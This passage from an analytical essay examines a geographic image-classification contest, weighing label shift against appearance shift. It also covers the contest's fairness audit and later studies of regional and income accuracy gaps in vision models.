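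Suppose, using invented numbers, that "supermarket" applies to 1% of the training photos and 20% of the photos from a new region. The odds of the label are then 1/99 in training and 1/4 in the new region, which is 24.75 times as high. If the classifier gives a new photo a probability of 0.10 for "supermarket", the odds are 1/9. The correction multiplies these odds by 24.75, giving 2.75, or a probability of about 0.73. With a cutoff of 0.15, the classifier would leave the label out before the correction and include it afterwards.

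The last layer can make this correction by changing one constant per label. It computes each label's raw score as a weighted sum of the features plus that constant, and in the usual multi-label classifier this score is the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding about 3.2 (the natural logarithm of 24.75) to the constant therefore multiplies the odds by 24.75.

A thousand tuning photos are enough to estimate this constant for a common label, since a label that applies to 20% of photos would appear on about 200 of them. A label that applies to one photo in 5,000 would probably not appear at all, but rare labels counted for little in the contest score.

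The correction is exact only under pure label shift, where photos with the label look the same in both places and so do photos without it. That is unlikely when thousands of other labels change in frequency at the same time. Appearance shift causes a more serious failure. If a network trained on white wedding dresses gives a photo of an Indian bride a probability of 0.001 for "bride", multiplying the odds by 24.75 raises that probability only to about 0.024.

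Tuning raised the best network's Stage 2 score by half while changing very little of the network, so its features must already have held much of the information it needed. The shopkeeper photo on phun.me is consistent with this, since tuning could hardly have produced the labels "grocery store" and "supermarket" if the features held no information about shops.

Ostyakov and Nikolenko also point to the sharp drop in validation scores after tuning. Label shift could cause this drop, because a constant that suits a label on 20% of photos is badly wrong where the label applies to 1%, but so could overfitting to 1,000 photos. The winners also retrained the weights and updated the batch normalization statistics, and they did not report how much each change, including the new constants, contributed. Adjusting only the constants would have been a cleaner test of label shift.

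The models tuned on an even mixture of old and new photos did well on both kinds, which is hard to explain by label frequencies alone because no single constant can be right for frequencies of both 1% and 20%. Memorized validation photos may explain part of this. The last layer may also have learned to tell the two collections apart and adjust its predictions to each. Photo collections are often easy to tell apart. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a new collection of photos of everyday objects from around the world. A simple classifier could tell its photos from those of an older collection 96% of the time, although the two collections also differed in what they showed.

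Label shift was probably a large part of the problem, then, and the claim that it was the main cause is plausible but untested.

### Whether the Stage 2 regions were new

Doshi presented the contest as a stress test of how models work beyond their training data. The winners found the geographic distributions of Stage 1 and Stage 2 very similar, and thought the organizers probably hadn't intended this. If the distributions were that similar, entrants who used the tuning labels had trained on 1,000 photos from nearly the same mix of places as the final test.

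Tuning raised the Stage 1 scores of the winners' six networks by 0.195 to 0.230 and their Stage 2 scores by 0.085 to 0.126, so 42% to 58% of the gain carried over, depending on the network. On the validation set, the same tuning lowered every network's score by more than 0.3. By this rough check, Stage 2 resembled Stage 1 much more than it resembled the training data, but the two test sets still differed substantially.

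The winners judged the similarity partly from world maps, which show where photos come from but not what is in them. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) uses a better method, measuring the distance between two regions' data as the least total change needed to turn one collection's image features into the other's. The researchers trained classifiers on Flickr photos from one country and tested them on photos from another, drawing on 62 countries. The greater this distance, the more accuracy the classifiers lost, with a rank correlation of about 0.71 in magnitude. The correlation with physical distance between the countries was weaker, at about 0.42. With a measurement like this before the contest, the organizers might have seen that their two test sets were too similar.

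The winning score of 0.392 is therefore misleading as a measure of generalization to unseen regions. It measures how well a team could adapt a classifier with a small labeled sample from similar places. The untuned group's score of 0.248 is closer to a measure of generalization.

Ostyakov and Nikolenko reply that developers can usually find a small labeled sample from the place where they want to use a model, or collect one cheaply. Ramaswamy and colleagues' later costs support this. They paid about $0.87 per photo for their collection, including checks, so 1,000 photos would cost under $900. Labeling everything in each photo, as the contest required, would cost more, but probably much less than building a new training set.

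This is a good argument for the method, but it doesn't make the contest a valid test of unseen regions. A developer has to know where the users are before collecting the sample, and an app may spread to places that nobody planned for. The tuned networks also still scored 32% to 41% lower on Stage 2 than on Stage 1, compared with 27% to 30% lower for the untuned ones. The sample came from roughly the right places and was useful, but an exact match would probably have been more useful.

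### The scores as a measure of fairness

MIT Technology Review reported a check in which four of the top five entries failed to recognize the Indian bride as a bride. Correcting for label frequencies may make such mistakes more likely. If "bride" is rarer in the tuning photos than in the training photos, tuning will lower the label's score on every photo, including photos of brides. The winning method could therefore raise the average score without improving recognition of the traditions that prompted the contest.

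Mahadev and Chakravarti's audit tested for a different kind of unfairness. It used portraits of people who had stated their own gender and race, and the fourth-placed model misclassified 23 of the 41 women and none of the 33 men.

Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this wide, even in so small a sample. If the 23 errors had been spread randomly across the 74 portraits, the probability that all of them would be on portraits of women is well under one in a million. The comparison by race is much less certain. On the researchers' measure, the gap from the European group was 0.238 for African portraits and 0.064 for East Asian ones. Each combination of race and gender had only 8 to 18 portraits, so a few faces could change these figures considerably.

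Mahadev and Chakravarti also looked for the parts of each picture that influenced the model. For "female" these were often around the eyes and chin. For "male" they included the cheekbones and, in many pictures, a patch of background unrelated to gender.

Label frequencies could also have contributed. If the training photos had many more "man" labels than "woman" labels, a face that was hard to classify would tend to get a higher score for "man". Mahadev and Chakravarti did not test this, and such an imbalance alone would not explain a difference between racial groups.

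The researchers conclude that the contest model improved on an ordinary classifier, but their baseline was weak. It was a small network, trained first on ImageNet and then on more than 200,000 pictures of film stars. It reached about 97% accuracy on other pictures of film stars, yet classified every European woman in the portraits as male. Beating it is weak evidence that the contest made classifiers fairer. They present the audit as a case study in how hard distributional skew is to solve, not as a criticism of the model.

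### What later studies found

Recent tests still find large gaps between regions, though the pattern depends on the task. In *Polytropos* (2026), a model correctly named the culture a museum object came from for 80% of East Asian objects, 55% of European ones and 25% of those from the Americas. A simple bias toward Western images would not explain why accuracy was so much lower for European objects than for East Asian ones.

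*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, on multiple-choice questions about different cultures. Averaged over all the models and question formats, accuracy was 74% for the United States and 47% for both Algeria and North Korea. On questions with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open Chinese model, scored 95% for China and 67% for Algeria. The strongest systems of late 2026 may do better. Training data is still skewed, because models of this kind are commonly trained on the image-caption collections in which Basu and colleagues found so few African and South American samples.

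Not every test finds a gap. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) had people rate how well a model's videos matched real tourist attractions, and found average scores of 3.00 for Africa and 3.02 for Europe. But the test included only eight African attractions and 249 European ones, and it treated scores up to a full point apart as equivalent. Tourists also photograph famous attractions more than most things in a country, so a model could depict them well and still do badly on ordinary kitchens.

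Better models have not reliably closed the gaps. *STAMP* (2026) tested models on a sample of Dollar Street, a collection of photos from homes around the world that records each household's income. It found that better models improved results for every income group but gained more accuracy on richer households. Google's *SigLIP 2* (2025) raised accuracy on Dollar Street to 55.2%, from 52.1% for its predecessor of the same size, but did little or nothing to narrow the differences by income or region. Its developers also filtered the training data to reduce gender bias, and the model's tendency to associate random objects with men fell from 35.5% to 7.3%. Gender bias and geographic gaps evidently need separate tests, as the 2021 audit had suggested.

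*DINOv3* (2025) compares three generations of models that learn from images without labels, and its results are somewhat more hopeful. The gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 19.7 percentage points in SEERv2 to 15.7 in DINOv2 and 14.0 in DINOv3. But DINOv3 still scored 90.9% on images from the high-income group and 69.6% on those from the low-income group.

In 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street and found large gaps in accuracy by income and between Western and non-Western countries. According to the summary of that work in *Classification for everyone* (Jindal, Singh and Gadgil, 2023), the gaps arose mainly because objects of the same kind differed in appearance and surroundings. Both are forms of appearance shift, which the contest winners had found hard to see.

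GeoDE is stronger evidence because it largely removes label shift. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected 61,940 photos of 40 kinds of object, with roughly equal numbers of each from six world regions. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, still scored 85.8% on photos from Europe and 78.7% on those from Africa. It recognized over 88% of European fences but only 60% of African ones, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region differed from the average by more than chance would normally produce.

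This doesn't refute the winners' diagnosis. Ramaswamy and colleagues deliberately chose objects that were likely to look different from place to place, while the contest used thousands of labels, many for things that look much the same everywhere. Their seven-point gap is also small compared with the contest's two-thirds drop, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Appearance shift can be serious for stoves and brides but still explain only a small part of the drop in a score averaged over all labels.

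The *GeoDE* project also ran into disagreement over what a word covers, which is neither label shift nor appearance shift. Workers at first sent in too few photos of stoves because they disagreed about which cooking appliances counted. The project had to specify that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface qualified. The contest's labels came partly from volunteers' own tags, so some apparent errors may also have been disagreements about words.

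Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. As models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. On GeoDE, progress on ImageNet did not predict any change in the gap. Five training techniques meant to make models more robust had small and mostly mixed effects, which is discouraging for the original hope behind the contest that better methods could make up for skewed data.

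In work by Jindal and colleagues, a network trained on photos from richer homes scored about 86% on similar photos and 63% on photos from poorer homes. Here too, domain adaptation worked less well than expected, and they suspected that the shift was too large for the method.

Last-layer tuning again did much better. Richards and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street photos. The largest accuracy gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on other Dollar Street photos. On GeoDE, which they had not used for retraining, it fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and average accuracy rose from 65% to 77%. Since GeoDE has similar numbers of each object from every region, differences in label frequency between regions can't explain the narrower gap there. Retraining the last layer can apparently also help with appearance shift when the network's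 features already capture the relevant differences. But both collections include photos from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Europe, so this experiment, like the contest, did not test the method on a region it had no labeled photos from.
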